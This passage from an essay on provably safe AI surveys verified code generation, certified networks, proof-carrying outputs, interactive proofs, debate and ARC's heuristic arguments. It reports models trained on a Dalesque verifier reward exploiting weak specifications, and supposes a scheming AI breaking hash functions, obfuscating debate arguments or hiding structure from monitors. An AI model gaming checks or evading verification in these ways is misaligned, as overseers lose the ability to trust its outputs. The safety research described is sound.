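In Necula's proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to supply both. They expect such code to replace neural networks in most powerful deployed systems, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. Networks would discover algorithms, and AI would then turn these into ordinary verified code. Either the network would write the code itself, or a second AI system would work out the algorithm from the network's weights.

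Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the code to perform worse than the network. They argue that a network's advantage is in learning, since training can improve it through many small adjustments to its weights, and that once trained, it is only one of several ways to run a large parallel calculation. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted as code grows with the network's intelligence, but he gives no measurements to support this. He and Omohundro also acknowledge that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, and that a system may need human-level general intelligence before it can convert most of its own knowledge into code, by which time it may be too late.

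In the talk, which dates from November 2025, Tegmark gave success rates for AI-written verified programs of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The figures come from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave language models a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof that it meets the specification. When the checker rejected an answer, the model saw the error messages and tried again, with five attempts on most tasks. It could change the program to make the proof easier. The rates in the talk count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, so the best single model did noticeably worse:

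| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus, a verification language for Rust | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

Most of these tasks have solutions under 100 lines. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successes by hand, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

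The rates rose quickly in 2026. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reruns 423 of the Lean tasks with GPT-5.4, which solved 24.6% of them in the original set-up. When the model could reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, it solved 60.3% within ten calls and 95.0% within fifty. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the number solved rose from 12 to 54. Most of the tasks that the model failed at ten calls therefore had a program with a proof of manageable length.

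Success rates are lower on harder tasks. *AlgoVeri* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% of 77 classical algorithms in Dafny but only 12% in Verus and in Lean. By August, the best model tested in *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) solved 48% of the same 77 in Lean. *P³* also includes tasks built from 108 real software libraries, where the proof often has to relate several functions to one another. Its method solved between 16% and 22% of these tasks, depending on the model.

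Li and colleagues test joint design directly by having the model plan the program and the proof together before writing either. One of their examples is a program that finds the largest number in a list. The program can compare the first number with the largest of the rest. The proof then follows the same steps, showing that if the program is right about the rest of the list, it is right about the whole list. A program that instead goes through the list while keeping a running maximum is shorter, but its proof needs an extra lemma about what happens when the running maximum starts from an arbitrary number. If the model has already chosen the second program, the need for this lemma may become clear only after the proof fails.

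Planning the program and its proof together solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two other methods, across all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In one task, the program had to delete a value from a balanced search tree. When the model wrote the program first, the program deleted the value directly, and the run reached 6,344 lines without a complete proof. With joint planning, the program rebuilt the tree instead, and the program and proof took 1,105 lines in total. The program that deletes directly may also have a short proof that the model missed, but the developer doesn't need to find it, because the other program already has one.

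AI also does well on proofs about code that somebody else has written. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested coding agents on 100 theorems from verified software projects, with the original proofs removed. Claude Code and Codex, without his framework, proved 93 to 100 of them under the benchmark's rules, depending on the model and settings. They proved 82 to 89 when he allowed only Lean's standard axioms, since some projects rely on lemmas that nobody has fully proved. With his framework and some human guidance, GPT-6 Astra also completed a development of about 28,600 lines of Lean. But people wrote the code in the benchmark's projects to verify it, and every theorem already had a proof, so the results are weak evidence about systems designed without a proof in mind.

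Searching over programs can turn up ones that exploit gaps in the specification, a drawback that checking a fixed program does not have. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models by rewarding them whenever the Dafny verifier accepted their program. The average reward from the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the accepted programs exploited weak specifications instead of doing what the task intended. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications, a later training run raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. A developer who lets AI choose the system therefore needs a better specification than one who only checks an existing system.

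### Verified programs that are too slow

A specification that leaves out running time lets the AI choose a slow program because it is easier to prove correct. A program that finds a number in a sorted list by checking every entry in turn has a simple proof, but binary search, which repeatedly halves the list, is much faster. Li and colleagues use this example to explain why they plan the program and the proof together.

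In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that produced verified programs for 141 of 250 competition programming problems. They then translated the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the original competition tests, which limit time and memory.

| Difficulty | Problems | Verified programs | Passed the tests | Too slow | Used too much memory |
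|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the verified programs failed by giving a wrong answer. Breen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to specifications that ignore efficiency and partly to the translation into Python, where Dafny's versions of sets and maps run slowly. They do not separate the two effects, so the table makes requiring a proof look worse than it is.

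Fast programs can have short proofs too. Binary search, for instance, is a standard exercise in verification courses. So the developer can add a requirement on running time, although the AI may then solve fewer tasks. Li and colleagues added one to the 189 tasks in the Verina set, and their best model solved 77%. In the tree-search work, GPT-5.4 solved 96% of the same tasks without one. The models and budgets also differed, so the requirement may explain only part of the gap.

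### Networks trained to be easy to verify

For tasks that nobody can code by hand, such as recognising images, a developer can keep the neural network but train it so that claims about it can be proved with little compute. The best-known approach uses interval bound propagation, the simplest kind of bound propagation, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network.

Suppose each input *x*ᵢ to a unit lies within *r*ᵢ of a central value *c*ᵢ. The weighted sum *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ then lies within |*w*₁|*r*₁ + … + |*w*ₙ|*r*ₙ of *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ. At a ReLU, the method replaces each negative bound with zero. Bounding the whole network takes about as much work as running it twice, so any claim the method can prove has a proof whose length is roughly proportional to the network's size.

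The bounds quickly become too loose to be useful on networks trained in the ordinary way, because the method ignores how values depend on one another. If two units both compute max(0, *x*) and the output is their difference, the output is always 0. But the method treats the two units as independent, so for *x* between 0 and 1 it allows any output between −1 and 1.

Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that training can correct much of the looseness in these bounds. For each training image, they bound the network's outputs over a small box of altered images around it. They penalise the network for the worst outputs the bounds allow, as well as for mistakes on the image itself. The boxes start at size zero and grow during training. Tighter bounds can lower the penalty, so the network learns weights for which the method gives tight bounds.

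The loss of accuracy depends on the task. Gowal's networks misclassified under 2% of handwritten digits, and the method proved over 90% of their answers robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the proofs covered changes to each pixel of up to about 3% of its range. The network classified only about half of the photographs correctly, while ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. The method could prove about a third of the network's answers both correct and robust.

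Some of that loss comes from requiring robustness, even without a proof. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained a network on attacks of the same size without requiring a proof. It classified about 87% of the photographs correctly and withstood their attack on a little under half, though a stronger attack might succeed more often. The drop from 87% to about 50% is therefore a better estimate of how much accuracy was lost by requiring a proof with these methods.

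Theorems about what such networks can express give some reason for optimism. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired while having almost exact interval bounds on every box of inputs. But their construction covers the input space with a grid, so the network's size can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

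Exact results are harder to get. Baader, Vechev and two colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact bounds on every box of inputs, even if the verifier uses the best linear bounds for each ReLU separately. One way to compute the larger of *x* and *y* is *x* + max(0, *y* − *x*). When both numbers are between 0 and 1, the larger is at most 1, but interval bounds allow an output of 2. The best linear upper bound on the ReLU is (*y* − *x* + 1)/2, so the total is at most (*x* + *y* + 1)/2, which can still reach 1½.

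Unless P equals NP, no fast procedure can convert every network into one that computes nearly the same function and has nearly exact interval bounds. If one existed, we could apply it to *N*, whose maximum is 0 if its formula is satisfiable and at most −1 otherwise. The new network's bounds would show which case holds, so we could decide satisfiability quickly. This doesn't conflict with the twin min(*N*, −½), because the twin makes only one chosen claim easy to prove, whereas nearly exact bounds would make every claim about the output's range easy to prove.

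### Attaching a proof to each output

The extra ReLU in the twin works because the network can check its own output before releasing it. The same idea works for any model *f* if a program can quickly decide whether releasing output *y* on input *x* is safe, and if one default output is known to be safe for every input. The developer then puts *f* inside a small program that releases *f*(*x*) if it passes the check and the default otherwise.

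The proof that this program is safe has two cases, one for each kind of output, and does not involve the weights of *f*. If *f* is already safe, the program never changes *f*'s output. Requiring a proof for this kind of safety claim therefore adds the time the check takes but does not reduce capability, even if the shortest proof about *f* itself is impossibly long.

Some conditions take too long to check directly. For example, a plan for an aircraft might have to be safe whatever the pilot of another aircraft does. The model can then supply a proof that its plan meets the condition, and the surrounding program runs a proof checker on the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest this for AI systems that nobody understands, which would have to prove that the actions they recommend are safe.

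Such a proof covers one situation and one plan instead of every input the model could receive. It can still be long, because it must cover everything the other pilot might do. But the model can choose a plan that is easy to prove safe. If two aircraft are 30 miles apart and can approach each other by at most 16 miles a minute, one subtraction proves that they will stay at least 14 miles apart for the next minute. A plan that brings them much closer might be just as safe, but proving it could require a detailed analysis of how each aircraft can turn.

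Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call their version of this idea proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule, and a program can decide whether any pair of input and output satisfies it. The AI system returns its answer with a proof that the answer follows the rule, and an independent program checks the proof. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer and proof in a ledger that nobody can later alter, so an auditor can check what happened.

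They built working examples for calculating tax, checking that an autonomous vehicle complies with rules, and explaining recommendations. Their rules can cover every member of a finite range, or how signals such as speed and distance change over a limited time, but not free-form prose, which is most of what a chatbot produces. They also do not try to establish that the inputs are authentic. These limits exist mainly because decidable rules are hard to write, not because of the length of the proofs.

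### Whether the most capable systems have short proofs

Critics can accept all of this and still object that perhaps only simple systems have short proofs, and every system above some level of capability has only proofs too long to write. The gate would remain sound, but developers would have to deploy weaker systems or reject capable ones that are in fact safe. In a competitive industry, some would skip the gate. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this by requiring the makers of powerful hardware to ensure that it does not run code without a proof, but such a rule would be hard to maintain if it kept the best systems out of use.

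The theorems about proof length do not support the restated objection, because they do not relate length to capability. A network and its twin can behave identically, and therefore be equally capable, while only the twin has a short proof. A critic would also have to show that designs that check each output before releasing it have no short proofs.

The performance lost in building a system that comes with a short proof seems to depend more on the kind of claim being proved than on how capable the system is. A program cannot enforce robustness to small changes in an image by checking one output at a time, because it would need the original image and receives only the altered one. Developers have to build robustness into the whole network, and certified training lost a lot of accuracy doing this. A DNA synthesis service, by contrast, can refuse any order that lacks a proof, so its safety does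 not depend on how the model works.

A safe default is not always available. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. The system must then always have a provably safe action ready. An aircraft, for example, could take each new step only if it can prove that a safe route to an airport will remain afterwards, and otherwise keep to the last route it proved safe. This will sometimes rule out a faster route that was safe but could not be proved safe, and the time lost depends on how cautious the provable routes have to be.

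Rejections are currently common for ordinary software. In the 108 library tasks that Li and colleagues built, the original library's behaviour satisfied each specification on all the test inputs, so a correct program probably exists for most of them. Their best model produced a correct program with a proof for only 24. A gate that relied on that model would have rejected the other 84 or left them unwritten. The rise from 60% to 95% on the shorter tasks suggests that many of these failures occur because the model doesn't find a program and proof that exist, and that better AI will fix them, but nobody has yet shown this for whole libraries.

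Nobody has measured how much ability a general-purpose AI agent would lose if its outputs had to come with proofs, either. The benchmarks for verified code measure how often AI can meet a specification someone has already written, and the certified networks are small image classifiers. An agent that writes software, gives advice and operates other programs produces some outputs that a checker could handle and many that it could not. If the agent needed proofs only for actions that could do serious harm, such as running code on a hospital's computers, it could keep most of its abilities. Its developer would still need to separate those actions from harmless ones, and a persuasive message may do harm without falling under any rule a program can check.

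## Cheap checking without a written-out proof

Premise 5 is that assurance requires a written proof, which a checker reads in full. The Cook–Reckhow theorem is about checkers of this kind, which use no random numbers and never accept a false claim. If a checker can instead ask the prover randomly chosen questions and tolerate a tiny chance of error, it can confirm in polynomial time that a formula is unsatisfiable, even if there is no short proof of this.

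### The sumcheck protocol

In an interactive proof, a checker that uses random numbers exchanges messages with a prover it does not trust. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the checker. If the claim is false, any prover has only a small probability of convincing the checker, no matter how much computation the prover uses.

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, introduced the algebraic technique behind the best-known example, the sumcheck protocol. The first step turns a formula into a polynomial that equals 1 at satisfying assignments and 0 at all others. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. The formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₁) and (not *x*₂), which we encoded earlier as a network, becomes

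*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂)(1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂).

The sum of *P* over all assignments is the number of satisfying ones, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum is 0. With two variables we could add the four values ourselves, but *n* variables give 2^*n* values, so the protocol instead removes one variable per round.

Both sides calculate modulo a prime, here 101, so they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prime must be larger than 2^*n*, because otherwise a non-zero count could leave the remainder 0. The variables can now take values such as 3, which have no logical meaning but help catch lies.

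In round one, the prover adds up *P* over the values of *x*₂ and sends the resulting polynomial in *x*₁, which is *X*(1 − *X*). Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, as claimed. The checker doesn't know whether this is the right polynomial, so it picks a random number, 3, and calculates 3 × (1 − 3) = −6. The prover now has to show that *P*(3, 0) + *P*(3, 1) is −6.

In round two, the prover sends *P*(3, *X*), which is (3 − 2*X*)(−2)(1 − *X*). Its values at 0 and 1 are −6 and 0, which add up to −6 as required. The checker picks 5, where the polynomial equals (−7)(−2)(−4) = −56. No variables are left, so the checker calculates *P*(3, 5) directly from the formula, also gets −56, and accepts.

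Dropping the last clause shows how the protocol catches a lie. The remaining formula, (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₁), has one satisfying assignment, so the true sum is 1 and the true polynomial for round one is 1 − *X*². A prover that claims a sum of 0 can't send this polynomial, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. Suppose it sends *X*(1 − *X*) again. The two polynomials agree only at *X* = 1, so if the checker picks 3, the prover has to defend the value −6 when the true value is −8. The prover then needs another false polynomial for round two, and the final calculation exposes the lie unless the checker happens to pick a number where the false and true polynomials agree.

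Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. A false claim therefore goes undetected in one round with probability at most *d*/*p*, where *p* is the prime, and through *n* rounds with probability at most *nd*/*p*. In the example, this bound is 4/101, or about 4%, and a larger prime makes it negligible. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 three-literal clauses, the prime has to exceed 2^1000, so the chance of error is below one in 10^290. The prover sends about 13,000 coefficients, which take up less than two megabytes.

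A record of this conversation is not a short proof. If the lying prover had known that the checker would pick 3, it could have sent −3*X*² + 7*X* − 2 in round one. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 0, and its value at 3 is the true one, −8, so the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The record is convincing only to somebody who trusts that the prover could not predict the checker's numbers, so the protocol doesn't contradict the Cook–Reckhow theorem.

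In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs checkable in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. PSPACE contains coNP, so every true safety claim about a ReLU network that runs once has such a proof. Safety claims about controllers that run for a number of steps written as a numeral are coNEXP-complete. Interactive proofs could cover all of these claims only if PSPACE contained coNEXP, which few complexity theorists expect.

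### What the prover has to compute

To send its first polynomial, the standard prover adds up values over 2^(*n*−1) assignments. For 1,000 variables, no computer could do this. A better prover may need less computation on some formulas, but probably not on all of them. If an honest prover always ran in polynomial time, we could run both the prover and the verifier ourselves and decide in polynomial time, with a tiny chance of error, whether any given formula is unsatisfiable. The protocol therefore avoids a long written proof, but the prover's running time becomes the obstacle.

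The sumcheck prover's task can be hard even when an ordinary proof is trivial. Suppose we take any formula *F* that does not mention *x*₁ and add the clauses "*x*₁" and "not *x*₁". Resolution proves the result unsatisfiable in one step. But the correct polynomial for round one is *X*(1 − *X*) multiplied by the number of assignments that satisfy *F*, so an honest prover has to count those assignments, which is usually harder than deciding whether any exist.

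Interactive proofs are most useful when a solver can finish its search but the record of that search is too long to store or check. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) note in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* that resolution proofs for complex formulas can run to petabytes. They built a solver that takes part in a protocol similar to sumcheck. It represents formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test variables in a fixed order and merge identical subgraphs. The prover can get the polynomials it needs from the diagrams the solver already builds, so answering the checker only adds work proportional to the total size of those diagrams.

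They tested the solver on standard benchmarks of formulas that also contain "for all" and "there exists", and it was competitive with the best solvers that give no certificate. The solver and the checker exchanged about a tenth as much data as existing written proofs need, and the checker's running time was negligible. The chance of error was at most 10^−10, and repeating the check *k* times reduces that bound to 10^(−10*k*). But the diagrams can become exponentially large, and then the solver never gets far enough to answer questions.

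*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a general result by Omer Reingold and colleagues that a checker can confirm a computation taking *T* steps and *S* units of memory in about *S*² time, ignoring factors that depend on the logarithm of *T*. This suits a case-splitting search, since the search only has to remember the branch it is working on. On the parity network with 101 inputs, a checker could in principle confirm the search without reading its roughly 10^29 leaves, but the prover would still have to go through them all.

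### Fewer rounds, and randomised written proofs

The sumcheck protocol needs one round per variable, and there are strong reasons to think that a few rounds would not be enough. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved in 1987 that if every problem in coNP had an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with NP and coNP and goes up by alternating "there exists" and "for all". If it collapsed, all the classes above some level would be equal, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. In *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, Selman and Sengupta (2004) proved that even if the number of rounds were allowed to grow as a power of log *n*, such proofs for coNP would collapse the exponential hierarchy, the exponential-time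 counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy.

The 1987 theorem also covers written proofs that a checker tests with random numbers, since these are interactive proofs with a single message. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some true safety claims have no polynomial-size written proof, even if the checker is allowed to use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake.

Randomness can still shorten proofs, though they remain exponentially long. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, gives written proofs of about 2^(*n*/2) bits for the number of satisfying assignments of a circuit with *n* variables, provided that the circuit is not too deep. The checker needs about 2^(*n*/2) steps. A proof that the number is 0 shows that the circuit is unsatisfiable.

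In the two-variable example, the method stops after round one. The prover writes down *X*(1 − *X*). The checker picks 3, calculates *P*(3, 0) + *P*(3, 1) = −6, and confirms that the written polynomial also equals −6 at 3. It then adds the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 to get the total, 0. With *n* variables, the written polynomial encodes one partial sum for each assignment to half of the variables. The checker tests it at one random point by summing over the other half. It picks that point only after the prover has committed to the polynomial, so anyone can repeat the check later with new random numbers, which a record of an interactive proof doesn't allow.

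Halving the exponent makes a large difference at some sizes. If we ignore smaller factors, a proof for 100 variables shrinks from 2^100 symbols to 2^50. The machine from the introduction would take 40,000 years to write the longer proof and about a thousandth of a second to write the shorter one. At 200 variables, the randomised proof itself has 2^100 symbols and would take 40,000 years to write.

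Williams compared this with a conjecture that ordinary written proofs for formulas with longer and longer clauses can't be much shorter than 2^*n*. If the algorithm that OpenAI announced in October 2026 is correct, it would refute that conjecture too, but Williams's result would still be useful for the wider class of circuits it covers.

### Succinct arguments

Cryptography can shorten what the checker reads much further, as long as the prover has limited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, trace the method to Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, say 32 bytes, in such a way that nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same result. The classic version works as follows:

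1. The prover takes an ordinary certificate and rewrites it with a lot of redundancy, so that any attempt to justify a false claim causes errors in many places. The PCP theorem guarantees that such a rewriting exists, and that reading as few as three random bits gives some chance of catching an error.
2. The prover hashes the pieces of the rewritten certificate, then hashes pairs of hashes, and continues until only one hash is left. It sends that hash to the checker and can't change the certificate afterwards without being able to break the hash function.
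3. The checker asks for the pieces at several random positions. The prover sends each piece with the hashes that connect it to the final one.
4. To avoid the conversation altogether, the prover can derive the positions from the final hash. The result is a single short string that anybody can check.

For the 125-terabyte proof considered earlier, connecting one bit to the final hash takes about 50 hashes, or 1,600 bytes, and the rewriting adds a little to this. Even for a certificate of 2^100 symbols, 100 hashes would be enough. Succinct arguments therefore save the checker from reading the whole certificate, but they add to the prover's work, because the prover still has to find it and write it out, and then has to hash it as well. A certificate of 2^100 symbols remains infeasible for this reason.

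Many different inputs must share the same 32-byte hash, so strings that would get a false claim accepted generally exist. The method is sound only because finding one would take too much computation, which is why cryptographers call the result an argument instead of a proof. This matters if the prover is a powerful AI system that may be scheming, because it could get a false claim accepted if it discovered a weakness in the hash function. Chen and colleagues note that arguments of this kind are already widely used in practice.

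### Debate between two provers

All these methods need a precise definition of the computation they check, because they turn it into polynomials or encode every step. They therefore can't check a safety rule that depends at some step on human judgement, such as whether a passage in a contract is misleading. For such cases, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that one AI system defend an answer and another attack it in front of a human judge.

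Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of debate in which the honest side never needs more than polynomial time. In their simplest protocol, the first debater writes out all *T* steps of a computation, the second names one step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the judge cannot look up individual steps, the first debater can instead state what the computer's memory contained halfway through. The second debater picks the half that it thinks contains the error, and they repeat the process on that half until one step is left. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. Both protocols require a constant number of human judgements, however long the computation is.

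They also cover human answers that vary from person to person, provided that a small change in the probabilities of those answers changes the final result by at most *K* times as much. The number of judgements then grows with *K*² but not with *T*. The published protocol has large constants, though, and needs roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step even when *K* = 1. A practical version would have to use far fewer.

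These theorems cover claims that a given polynomial-time computation produces a certain answer, and claims that some solution, supplied by a debater, passes a check that people could carry out in full if they had enough time. A safety claim with a polynomial-size certificate is of the second kind, so debate can spare the judge from reading the certificate. The theorems don't cover true safety claims that have no such certificate.

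A better protocol of the same type would not remove this restriction. Suppose the rule is precise, so no human judgement is needed. Both honest debaters run in polynomial time once they have the proposed solution, so a checker that received it could run the whole debate itself. The solution would then be a short written proof that a randomised checker could verify, and we have seen that such proofs can't exist for every true safety claim unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

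Debate can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power, but real AI systems don't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to the "obfuscated argument" problem, in which a dishonest debater quickly produces an argument with a flaw that an honest debater would need exponential time to find. A debate in which the second debater wins by presenting a counterexample has a similar weakness. If that debater presents none, the judge learns only that it didn't find one.

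The method also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements and that training leads them to use the honest strategy. Chen and colleagues add that the two debaters must have equal abilities and that one of them must be truthful. They show that the second debater is unnecessary when changing up to 1% of the human answers would not change the result of the computation. A checker can then test a random sample of the answers instead. In their most efficient protocol for this, the sample size depends on that 1% and not on the total number of answers. No such method can work for every computation, because some results depend on every answer being right.

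### Heuristic arguments and the no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, hopes for short arguments that are weaker than proofs. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns this principle into a conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates never give the same output for two different inputs.

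Let *C* be a reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. Let *P*(*C*) be the statement that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program *V*, which reads a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every *C* for which *P*(*C*) is true, there is some π of length polynomial in the size of *C* such that *V* accepts *C* and π;
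- for 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such π.

*P*(*C*) has the form of a safety claim, with the inputs that end in *n* zeros as the permitted set and the outputs that end in *n* zeros as the forbidden one. For a random circuit, *P*(*C*) would be true only by an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2^(2*n*) permitted inputs, and if outputs behave randomly, each input leads to a forbidden output with probability 2^(−*n*). The expected number of counterexamples is then about 2^*n*, and the chance of having none is about e^(−2^*n*), which for *n* = 10 is about one in 10^445. So if a circuit has no counterexample, presumably some structure in the circuit explains why, and the conjecture is that a short string can always describe that structure.

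Deciding whether *P*(*C*) is true is coNP-hard. If *V* had to reject every circuit with a counterexample, whatever the advice, its advice strings would be short proofs for a coNP-hard problem, and NP would equal coNP. Under the conjecture, *V* must accept every circuit for which *P*(*C*) is true, but it may also accept some for which *P*(*C*) is false, as long as these are rare among random circuits. They can include every hard case that someone builds on purpose. The conjecture can therefore hold even if NP and coNP differ.

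One of the center's examples shows how weak the resulting assurance can be. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* without any visible structure. Only the 2^*n* settings of the middle bits matter, and each has a 2^(−*n*) chance of giving a counterexample, so we expect one counterexample. The chance of having none is about 1/e, or 37%. *V* has to accept every such circuit without a counterexample, and nothing visible distinguishes these circuits from the rest, so it would probably accept the other 63% too. When *V* accepts a circuit, then, the claim is no longer surprising, but it can still be more likely false than true.

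In other cases the same kind of reasoning gives much stronger evidence. The earlier claim that a pseudorandom generator never outputs a string *y* chosen by coin flips may have no short proof, but it is almost certainly true because there are far more strings than seeds. Similarly, in a heuristic argument, we can presume that the small errors that weakened the compact proofs are independent and mostly cancel.

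But someone might have chosen *y* by running the generator on a secret seed, in which case the same comparison would make a false claim look almost certain. A heuristic argument is reliable only if it leaves out no relevant structure, and a scheming system that trained its own successor could deliberately hide such structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that, if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, somebody could obfuscate a network so thoroughly that no analysis of the finished weights would help. The center proposes watching the training process and recording structure as it appears.

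### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center's practical aim is to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^−18, and we would need about 10^18 random tests to see it once. If we know about the three events, we can estimate each one's probability separately from a few million tests and multiply the results.

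The center calls its general version the matching sampling principle. The principle is that every network has an explanation, at most proportional in length to the list of the network's weights, that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random tests using the same total computation. The program must also derive its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The center has no formal definition of this requirement, so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture. If it is right, every network has a short explanation of this kind, even though some may be too irregular for a short proof.

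An estimated probability is a weaker guarantee than a safety claim. If one input in 2^100 causes a catastrophe, the estimate for random inputs can be accurate and reassuring, but an adversary who knows that input can still use it. The center would therefore also search for input distributions that make catastrophes more likely and train the model against them. Level 9 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which the estimate does not provide.

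The best results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. The method carries an approximate description of the distribution of values, including averages and correlations, from one layer to the next. For networks of fixed depth and width *n*, with random weights and polynomial activation functions, the paper proves that the method reaches a given small error about *n* times as fast as sampling. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, with a larger advantage for rarer events. But random weights contain no learned structure, and the hard part of the plan is finding and describing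 that structure in trained networks.

As of November 2026, the Alignment Research Center had posted neither a proof nor a refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture. The center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out that some circuit satisfies *P* by chance. It might still find a program *V* that seems to work. The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that the small circuits that satisfied *P* in one set of experiments had very obvious structure, but this may not hold for large circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

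Even if explanations exist, the center has to find them. It hopes that a program running alongside training could build one using about as much compute as the training itself, which would double the compute needed to produce a model. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the difficulty that an explanation of limited length would have to leave out irrelevant behaviour but reliably cover any scheming, even though scheming may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training. The center says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and that it would regard continued failure on simple models as a serious warning.
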